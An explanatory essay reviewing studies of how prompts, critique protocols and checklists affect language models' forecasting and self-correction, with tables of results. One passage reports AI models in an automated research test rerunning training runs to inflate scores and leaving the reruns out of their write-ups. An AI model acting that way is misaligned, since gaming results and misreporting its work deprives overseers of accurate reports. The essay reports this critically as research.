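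*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasting advice on language models. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had run the Good Judgment Project. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The answers all became known after the models' training data ended and by the end of 2024. One question asked whether Ukraine would regain Crimea that year, and another whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on December 15 than on December 8.

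The control prompt contained only a request for a probability. Each of the other 37 prompts changed or added something, such as an instruction to start with the historical frequency of similar events. The researchers registered their analyses in advance, which prevents them from choosing the one with the most favorable result afterwards.

The table shows some of the results. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 1, and a negative difference is an improvement. The last column gives the average distance of the forecasts from 50 percent, a rough measure of confidence.

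| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simple analysis | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 13.4 points |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 | 15.4 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | −0.009 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | −0.008 | 13.9 |
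| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 13.7 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

With 37 comparisons, about two would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level even if no prompt had any effect. Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for this. In their main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models, only two prompts still differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. These were Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select, in which the model generates five candidate answers, weighs their strengths and weaknesses and picks one.

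The simple analysis averages each prompt's difference from the control. In this analysis, the same two prompts were significantly worse after correction, but three others were significantly better: base rate first, "out of 100 similar cases", and a prompt to state a general principle before answering. The two analyses therefore give different results for base rates, which matters because base rates are the part of forecasting advice best supported by evidence from humans.

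A possible reason is that the software compared each prompt with the average prompt instead of the control. That would explain why the 37 published estimates in the main analysis add up to almost exactly zero, and why each is about 0.005 less favourable than the simple difference. The correction also seems to have been applied twice. The estimate for base rate first is about two standard errors from zero, which normally means a p-value near 0.04, but the table lists 0.25 before correction and 0.77 after it. With a single correction, the best prompt would have a p-value of 0.13, which is still not significant.

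The simple analysis errs in the other direction by treating about 390 forecasts as independent, when they are four models' answers to the same 100 questions. If the four models' results were perfectly correlated, the advantage of the base-rate-first prompt would be only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Base rate prompts probably helped a little. Scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016, which is 5 to 7 percent of the models' average score and about as much as training improved people's scores in the last two years of the Good Judgment Project. Base rate prompts also did better than premortem, self-critique and debate prompts, as studies of people suggested they would, but the differences are too small to rank the prompts reliably.

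The prediction about confidence was less accurate. Imagining failure makes people less confident, but the premortem prompt made the models slightly more confident, moving their forecasts further from 50 percent. The comparison is loose because the prompt had the models imagine both that the event had happened and that it had not. Telling the models to beware of overconfidence hardly changed their forecasts.

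The self-critique prompt, the closest to self-review, had the model explain its reasoning, look for errors or omissions and correct them in one response. Its effect was indistinguishable from zero. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for moral questions: GPT-4.1 was right 50.3 percent of the time with a plain prompt and 49.0 percent with a self-correction prompt that used more than eight times as many tokens. A thought-experiment prompt used about 30 times as many and scored 27.4 percent.

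### Why the Bayesian prompt did harm

The Bayesian prompt told the model to begin with a prior probability from historical data, then give an updated probability for each new piece of information. This is a more elaborate version of the advice to start from a base rate and adjust, so the prompt's results complicate the case for that advice.

The Brier score helps to explain the damage. If a forecast is 0.5 + *d*, its score is

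- 0.25 + *d*² − *d* if the event happens
- 0.25 + *d*² + *d* if it does not.

Moving a forecast away from 50 percent always adds a penalty of *d*², so it improves the score only if the forecasts lean the right way often enough. The published means and standard deviations imply an average *d*² of about 0.036 for the control and 0.063 for the Bayesian prompt. If the bolder forecasts contained no extra information, the score should have worsened by the difference, 0.027, and in the simple analysis it worsened by 0.025. The Bayesian prompt therefore seems to have made the models' forecasts more confident without adding information.

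Prompting for the base rate first also made the forecasts bolder. That alone would have worsened the score by about 0.012, but the score improved by 0.016, so the forecasts must have leaned toward the correct outcome more often.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to carry it out. Alternatively, the models may have had little to update on, since they could not search for news and had to take each "new piece of information" from the question or from memory. Several of these pieces may restate the same fact, and a model that updates on each one counts that fact several times. ACH users made the same mistake with correlated clues.

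*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) supports the idea that the inputs are the problem. Jhang tested models on problems that have a correct Bayesian answer, and a short prompt that broke the update into arithmetic steps brought the error close to its minimum. Models can evidently apply Bayes' rule when a problem supplies the numbers, but in forecasting questions they have to estimate the numbers themselves.

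Jhang's results also bear on propose-evaluate-select. One prompt asked for several candidate estimates, and another also asked for a weight on each. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. When Jhang averaged the weighted responses with and without their weights, the results differed by less than a tenth of a point. Having to produce weights therefore made the estimates themselves worse, so an extra evaluation step in a prompt can do harm even if nobody uses its output.

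### Compound prompts and reasoning models

Adding a single sentence to a prompt may be too weak a test, since real protocols combine several steps. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions, using the same four models plus two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the more promising sentences from the first study, others came from earlier research, and the rest came from automatic prompt-writing tools.

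The prompt closest to a full critique protocol combined a base rate, a list of pros and cons, a premortem, alternative scenarios and the "out of 100" question. It had the best score of the 18, with an improvement of 0.009 in the main analysis and 0.017 in the simple one, but neither was significant after correction. The researchers had picked its parts because they did well on these same 100 questions, which should have raised its score. Combining techniques did not reliably increase the improvement, since a premortem with scenarios did no better than either alone.

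The only significant result in the main analysis was again harmful. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had written a prompt that takes the model through these steps:

1. Rephrase the question as a statement.
2. Give the odds that it is true.
3. Think of two or three related statements that would make it more or less likely.
4. Give new odds on the assumption that each related statement is true.
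5. Settle on final odds.

This prompt raised the Brier score by 0.023 in the main analysis. In the simple analysis, the increase was 0.016 and was not statistically significant after correction. The average forecast with this prompt was 50 percent, while individual models' reported averages across all prompts ranged from about 42 to 45 percent. The higher average resembles the unpacking effect in people's forecasts. The result also shows that a model cannot necessarily use a procedure that skilled people recommend.

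These models are old. Current ones reason at length without being told to, so a "think step by step" prompt would probably help them less, though a base rate reminder might still help. The question set also includes weather comparisons a week ahead, which are close to a coin toss for a model that cannot look up a forecast, so no prompt can improve accuracy on them much.

Systems that forecast well rely on more than prompt wording. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that outperformed a superforecaster baseline, and recommends letting the model search for information, combining several forecasts, and correcting the results statistically. Search supplies facts that a critique cannot. Combining forecasts takes advantage of a model's ability to answer the same question repeatedly from a fresh start.

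### Twelve analytic techniques in HypoArena

Intelligence techniques are meant to widen the range of explanations as well as to sharpen a single probability. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases in six fields. Each case starts from a real document, such as a research paper or an accident report. The researchers used a model to remove the conclusions and leave the facts, and the tested models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

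Fifteen models answered in two modes. In the baseline, they answered in a single pass. In "agent mode", they could choose from 12 skills and run them in sequence. The skills came from the standard handbook of structured analytic techniques and included analysis of competing hypotheses, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy and a premortem that assumes the leading hypothesis is wrong. A judge model then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings similar to those used in chess. Baseline ratings spanned about 360 points from the best model to the worst.

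The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 58. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Stronger models did not benefit consistently more or less than weaker ones (the correlation between baseline rating and change was −0.10).

The average hides a difference between fields:

| | Average change in rating | Models that improved |
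|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | −25 | 3 of 15 |
| Finance, IT failures, accident investigation | +25 | 11 of 15 |

Intelligence analysis is more like investigating an accident than proposing an experiment, so perhaps the techniques suit the second group better. But the scientific cases also required a single hypothesis, while the others allowed several. Techniques that generate alternatives have an obvious advantage when the answer is a list, but when the model has to choose one, the alternatives help only if it chooses well.

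Zhong and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found a possible reason for some of the losses. In several cases, a model developed a rich set of explanations but left most of them out of its final answer. The researchers did not measure how often this happened. The mismatch is similar to that of the UK analysts whose conclusions did not follow from their own ACH matrices. A prompt could guard against these omissions by requiring the model to give a reason for each explanation it drops.

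The largest gain was on the financial cases, where Kimi K2.5's rating rose by about 207 points when it used the techniques. But the judge model that strongly preferred these answers also marked them as less well supported. When it scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5, the score for insight rose from 3.09 to 3.40, while the score for grounding in the facts of the case fell from 4.52 to 3.66 and the score for supporting evidence fell from 4.37 to 3.51.

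Human experts ranked the models much as the judge did, so the judge's preferences are not arbitrary. But HypoArena measures which hypotheses a judge prefers rather than which are true, and the models generated hypotheses from scratch instead of reviewing a draft. Because each model chose its own sequence of skills, the results also cannot show whether ACH, the assumptions check or any other single technique helped.

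### The steps that ACH requires of a model

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with known right answers that show where a model might go wrong with an ACH matrix. The tasks closely match the central steps of ACH, although the study did not test ACH itself. Seven models investigated simulated 20-gene networks that each had one hidden fault. The models could turn genes up or down and observe the effects before naming the fault.

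The models usually found the evidence they needed. When more than one fault fitted the initial symptoms but experiments could tell them apart, 91 percent of investigations included at least one result that favoured the true fault over a rival. The models named the right fault in only 30 percent of those investigations.

To find out why, the researchers took the records of 43 investigations, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them to all seven models with different amounts of help:

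| What the model received with the record | Range of accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible causes only | 51–74% |
| Neither | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion if they were told what each cause predicted. They had much more trouble working out the predictions themselves. ACH assumes the analyst can do this, because rating evidence as consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis predicts.

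Models were also poor at recognising inconclusive evidence. In 43 further items, the two causes' predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, so the correct response was that the evidence could not decide between them. Models gave this response only 30 to 53 percent of the time, and otherwise usually chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer. When the researchers gave the models a working hypothesis to keep or revise, the models abandoned it because of such evidence in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model.

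For ACH, this would mean a matrix with meaningless ratings in the rows that the analyst should delete. A model may therefore go wrong by the time it fills in the matrix. The human evidence did not show this problem because the UK analysts went wrong later, when they combined the ratings.

A prompt could address this by having the model write down what each explanation predicts before it looks at the evidence. In the customer support example, if the software cut reply times, teams without it should have seen no change. If fewer customers wrote in, the monthly message count should have fallen, and if new staff were the reason, the payroll should list them. Where two explanations predict the same thing, the model should say so and give that evidence no weight. The predictions may still be wrong, but the manager can check them more easily than a column of minus ones and minus twos.

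## Whether a model can find and fix its own errors

A critique protocol can tell a model where to look, but the model still needs three abilities: detecting that something in the draft is wrong, locating the faulty step or sentence, and writing a correct version.

In the customer support example, a model might flag "the software cut reply times by 20 percent" as too strong, identify the missing comparison with other teams as the problem, and rewrite the claim. It might also correctly flag the draft as wrong but attribute the error to the arithmetic, which is fine, and return a worse answer.

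### Accuracy after a review

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *b* the break rate and *f* the fix rate. Adding the right drafts that survive the review to the wrong ones that it repairs gives the accuracy afterwards:

*a*′ = *a* − *ab* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If a model is right 80 percent of the time, and self-review corrects 20 percent of its wrong answers (the fix rate) but spoils 10 percent of its right ones (the break rate), its accuracy falls to 76 percent. Out of 100 drafts, the review corrects 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls even though the fix rate is twice the break rate, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

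As before, the review helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a review that repairs 20 percent of wrong answers, this sets a limit on how many right answers it can afford to spoil:

| Drafts already right | Fix rate must exceed break rate by a factor of | Highest harmless break rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% |

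A strong model therefore needs a far more selective reviewer than a weak one, and in self-review it has to be that reviewer itself.

Repeating the review doesn't solve this problem. If both rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would move toward *f*/(*f* + *b*) wherever it started. With the figures above that is 67 percent, so the model would fall from 80 percent to 76, 73 and then 71, while a model that started at 50 percent would rise toward 67. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance stabilizes over repeated rounds and links this to falling uncertainty in the model, though a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

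The fix rate also doesn't show whether a review fails at finding errors or at repairing them. A model with a fix rate of 20 percent could notice 40 percent of its errors and repair half of those, or notice 20 percent and repair them all. Better questions might help the first model notice more errors, but it would need a different kind of help to repair more of the ones it notices.

### The early dispute

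The first results were positive. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 draft answers on seven tasks, then criticise and revise them for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average. The largest gains came on tasks where people or GPT-4 picked the version they preferred. In dialogue, for example, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent.

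On school maths, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94 percent of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source could tell the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

One of their smaller tests bears directly on protocols because it varied how specific the feedback was. The standard feedback named a phrase to change and a concrete way to change it. When reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with this feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 when it revised without feedback. When making code faster, its scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

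Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) disputed that models could correct their own reasoning. The reported gains from two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, were large, but both methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of review with and without access to the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right.

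| | First answer | Review stops when answer is right | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Stopping at the right answer sets the break rate to zero, because right answers are never reviewed again, so accuracy cannot fall however poor the reviewer is. Each common sense question has five options, so once an answer is known to be wrong, guessing at random among the untried options for up to two rounds would correct half the errors. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, which is nearly all of the reported gain.

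A second explanation for such gains is that the feedback prompt supplied instructions the first prompt lacked. One Self-Refine task asked for a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 percent before any self-correction, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

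They also varied the wording of the review prompt. On school maths, one review lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 62.0 percent to 43.5 percent when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0 percent when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. On common sense questions, the first prompt did better, with 37.5 percent accuracy after review compared with 24.0 percent for the second. The wording affected how much accuracy fell, but none of the three prompts they tried on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo raised it.

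### Locating the error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 53 percent of the time.

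The researchers had models judge the whole solution at once, judge each step with a yes or no, or reason at length about each step. Models were considerably worse at recognising solutions that contained no mistake when they used the last method than when they used the first. This is probably because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the chances are independent, ten checks will raise at least one about 40 percent of the time.

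To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its errors, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first mistake was, had it write a different version of that step, and let it continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers. Restarting from a random step corrected 5 to 22 percent, so some of the benefit came just from trying again. But restarting from the mistake worked better on every puzzle.

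Even so, the review could do harm. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, it corrected 43.9 percent of wrong answers but made 6.7 percent of right ones wrong, because some right answers rested on faulty steps. The researchers calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 68.6 percent, but lower it from 99 to 92.8 percent. By the formula above, review would lower accuracy for a model that starts above about 87 percent. The 6.7 percent figure is a rough estimate because it represents only 3 of 45 right answers.

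*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting studies and found no reliable evidence that, in general tasks, a model could use only its own feedback to improve a first answer produced with a good prompt. Models could revise well when they received good feedback, so the main difficulty was writing that feedback.

The survey identified three exceptions. Self-correction worked with reliable outside information (such as the result of running code), after large-scale training, and on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing a correct list in one go.

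Kamoi and colleagues also distinguished between whether a review improves the first answer and whether it works better than other uses of the same amount of computing. Many studies had tested only whether the answer improved. A single review takes three calls to the model, as does a vote among three independent answers, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths from 76.7 to 82.5 percent in Huang and colleagues' tests.

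### Results from 2026

Newer models do better, though the benefit still depends heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with no outside feedback. One task, SAT, asks the model to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true, and a solution is hard to find but easy to check. The other tasks in the table are BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

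The fix and break rates below follow from the published counts of answers that changed:

| Task and model | Right before | Right after | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH open questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH open questions, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
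| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

The SAT results are the clearest success for unaided self-review in this literature, and they fit Kamoi and colleagues' exception for tasks that are easy to check. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, also shows the selectivity that the formula requires. On the open BBEH questions it corrected few errors, but it changed only about one in 200 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy still rose.

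A model's accuracy can rise after self-review even when it reviews badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77 percent of its right answers, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few to lose. Review this unreliable resembles answering again from scratch. If a model that started at 50 percent accuracy abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, its accuracy would fall to under 18 percent.

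Self-review helped more on BBEH subtasks whose answers two judge models rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-review with a vote among several answers, so some of the gains may come from having a second attempt.

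Models struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they can see a correct solution, according to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025). *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) covers three models on harder school maths, and its results suggest that a model doesn't always need to find an error before fixing it. Claude detected only 10 percent of its errors but corrected 29 percent, presumably because a model can reach the right answer by working through the problem again without identifying its earlier mistake.

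Hints about the error's location made all three models worse, the opposite of what Tyen and colleagues found. This may be because their method deleted the faulty step, while a hint may leave it visible to the model.

The same paper reports that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors. DeepSeek, which was right 94 percent of the time, corrected 16.7 percent of its errors, while GPT-3.5, which was right 66 percent of the time, corrected 26.8 percent. The paper proposes that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper". That is plausible, but DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and fixed about 5, so the difference could easily be chance. At 94 percent accuracy, fixing 16.7 percent of errors helps only if the model changes no more than about 1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

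### Errors in a model's own text

Models also seem to be more lenient towards their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in a user's message that the model replied to or in the model's own unfinished answer, which it then continued.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28 percent when the error is in its own output, the blind spot is 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open non-reasoning models and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Since the models could correct the error in the user's message, they did not lack the knowledge to fix it.

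This figure does not measure how often models miss their real mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, so leniency toward their own work accounts for at least that share of the uncorrected errors. For the rest, the models may not have known the right answer, or may have failed to use what they knew.

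The test also differs from ordinary self-review. In the test, the model continues its own answer without being asked to check it. With a critique prompt, the model receives its draft in a new message with a request to find faults, which may already remove part of the blind spot.

Research on what happens inside models supports the same conclusion. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into reasoning models' working. In 55 to 78 percent of school maths problems, DeepSeek's R1 models carried the error through to the end of their working but then gave the correct final answer. In one case, the working ended with $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18.

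The researchers compared the models' internal activity during these recoveries with their activity in ordinary runs that had no planted error. The average difference gave them a "critique vector". Adding this vector to a model's internal activity as it ran made the model better at spotting mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. This suggests that models have some capacity for criticism that their written reasoning does not show.

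But the models rarely recovered when the errors were their own. On the same kind of maths, Phan and colleagues' published counts imply that a model whose working went wrong still gave the right answer only about 5 to 11 percent of the time. Models tend to know enough to correct planted errors, which they usually would not have made themselves, but they may make their own errors precisely because they lack the knowledge to correct them.

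### Training models to check themselves

Training can change how models treat their mistakes, so the results from 2023 do not set a fixed limit. Tsui found that ordinary training examples hardly ever contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of these examples had nothing to do with maths, but the improvement was on maths problems, so the training probably taught the model a habit of checking more than new mathematics.

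Models trained to reason at length show little or no blind spot. After planted errors, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57 percent of the time, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, did so 91 percent of the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate to 90 percent. A prompt can therefore sometimes bring out an ability that would otherwise need training to activate.

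Other training results are more modest. Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, trained small models using questions the models had written about their own work, such as "What if this step is wrong?", much like a premortem for each step. The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points, but the results tables show 0.2 to 2.7. Using three critics helped less than using one or two. The training also rewarded correct answers, so the models were not learning from self-criticism alone.

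Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes on four of their puzzles and tested it on the fifth. In four of five cases it did better than a much larger model that was only prompted, but it located the mistake correctly at most 38 percent of the time, and they estimate that a useful reviewer needs 60 to 70 percent. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that further refinement with ReVISE, a trained verifier, also makes the output worse under some conditions.

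Trained self-checking is a good reason to expect more from self-review than the early studies suggested. It is weaker evidence for critique prompts, because the training changes the model itself, which a prompt does not, and much of it relies on problems with known answers. The manager's question about reply times has no known answer to train on, and nobody has shown how far self-checking learned on maths and code carries over to questions like it.

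### Errors that a model notices and leaves in

A model that finds an error may not act on it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training models. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the improvement from a recent human-designed method, and Fable 5's achieved none.

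Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their working shows they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were.

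Detection worked in this case, and the failure came afterwards. Owen and Bye do not determine whether the model was cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. A protocol could require the model to list every run and explain which ones the result depends on. But a model that leaves out the reruns once may do so again, so someone should compare the list with the logs.

Models can also misjudge the value of their work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the original researchers firmly rejected both results. The reasons included the agents' poor sense of what was good enough to publish and their failure to backtrack effectively from approaches that were not working.

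### What a protocol can change

A protocol mainly changes what a model pays attention to. Like an instruction to raise objections, it can help when the model has the relevant fact or skill but did not use it, as when the draft ignored the monthly message counts that the manager supplied. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which the model first writes an abstract description of the task and then uses it to correct its answer. The model can then check the answer against the description as well as its own impression of whether the answer looks right.

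If the manager never supplied the counts, the model can only note in its review that they are missing and state the claim less confidently. The same is true of facts the model never learned. Requiring a correction in such cases encourages the model to make one up.

A protocol can also change how readily the model objects, which for a strong model may matter more than finding additional errors. It could require the model to identify the faulty step, give a reason specific to this draft, and keep the original answer if it finds neither. These rules would probably lower the fix rate somewhat, so they help only if the break rate falls enough to compensate. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, lowering the fix rate from 20 to 12 percent and the break rate from 4 to 1 percent would turn a 1.6-point loss in accuracy into a 0.3-point gain.

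## Checklists and lists of questions

Many critique protocols are lists: questions for the model to answer about its draft, or criteria for the draft to meet. How much a list helps depends on who wrote it and what they knew. For the customer support draft, which credits new software with faster replies, four kinds of list might contain these items:

| Kind of list | Example item |
|---|---|
| Generic questions, the same for every draft | What did I assume? |
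| Questions the model writes for this task | What else changed for the team in March? |
| Criteria from someone who knows what a good answer contains | Does the answer compare this team with teams that did not get the software? |
| Criteria this draft failed | The answer does not compare this team with teams that did not get the software. |

The model has to find the missing comparison itself when it is given only the generic question. The criterion specifies the comparison, so the model only has to check whether the draft makes it. If someone reports that the draft failed the criterion, the model only has to fix the draft. The more specific items help because another person has already done part of the reviewer's work. That person has to know roughly what a good answer looks like, and a manager who knew that might not have needed to ask the model.

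### RefineBench

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these differences matter. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including maths and statistics, questions from the California bar exam and essay questions from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 judged every item, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Each of the 34 models tested could revise its first answer up to four times.

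In one setting, the models received no feedback and could stop when they considered their answer finished. In another, they received the checklist items that their previous answer had failed. The researchers also gave two models the whole checklist without marking the failed items. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
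|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no guidance | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed items | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no guidance | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, failed items | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points, and one lost 2.5. The models date from 2025 but included the strongest of that time, and GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points.

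The first revision is the most informative. Gemini did almost as well with the whole checklist as with the failed items, and Llama did slightly better. Both models could evidently compare a draft with a list of criteria without being told where it fell short. In later rounds, Llama stalled just below 50 percent with the whole checklist but kept improving with the failed items, because GPT-4.1 gave it a new verdict each round. That verdict is external feedback, so the final figures for failed items are weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

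Some models could not make the repairs even when told what was missing. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1 percent when given the failed items, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 percent.

Lee and colleagues also gave models feedback on only half of each checklist. The models fixed what the feedback covered but still struggled with the other half, so a partial checklist mostly improves the parts of a draft that it mentions. ACH had a similar effect on the UK analysts, who covered more of the evidence but neglected the base rates that its steps leave out.

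DeepSeek-R1's unguided revisions show how a steady pass rate can hide damage. The share of its answers that passed barely moved, from 8.1 percent to 8.5 and then 8.6. The researchers also tracked changes between right and wrong, apparently for individual checklist items:

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| Right to wrong | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Wrong to right | 1.4% | 8.1% |
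| Stayed wrong | 53.3% | 47.8% |

The second revision fixed about 14 percent of the wrong items and broke 43 percent of the right ones. Over the two revisions, the share of right items fell from 45 to 33 percent. Since the pass rate held steady, most of the losses must have come from answers that had already failed at least one item. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70 percent less reasoning after its first turn, and by the third turn it was mostly confirming that its previous answer was good enough.

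### When the checklist is also the answer key

Much of the gain from the RefineBench checklists may come from information in the items, which would make it weaker evidence for structured review than it appears. A few source institutions supplied their own marking criteria, but for most problems three language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers then corrected them. GPT-4.1 used the same items to grade the revisions.

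A checklist for the manager's question could include the item "Does the answer compare this team with others?", which leaves the model to make the comparison. An alternative item, "Does the answer note that teams without the software also got faster?", states the result. A model could pass it by copying that result into the answer without checking anything.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is probably true of some drafts. But in an essay, a model may not know which points a particular examiner rewards, which is different from overlooking an error. Experts with PhDs judged 96 percent of a sample of the checklist items appropriate, so the criteria are reasonable, but other reasonable criteria might have passed different essays.

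A fairer test of the review step would include the checklist in the original request and then check whether a review still helped. Huang and colleagues did this for a sentence-writing task, and the first answer to a prompt with full instructions beat the self-corrected answer to a prompt without them. Good criteria that are available beforehand should therefore go in the first prompt.

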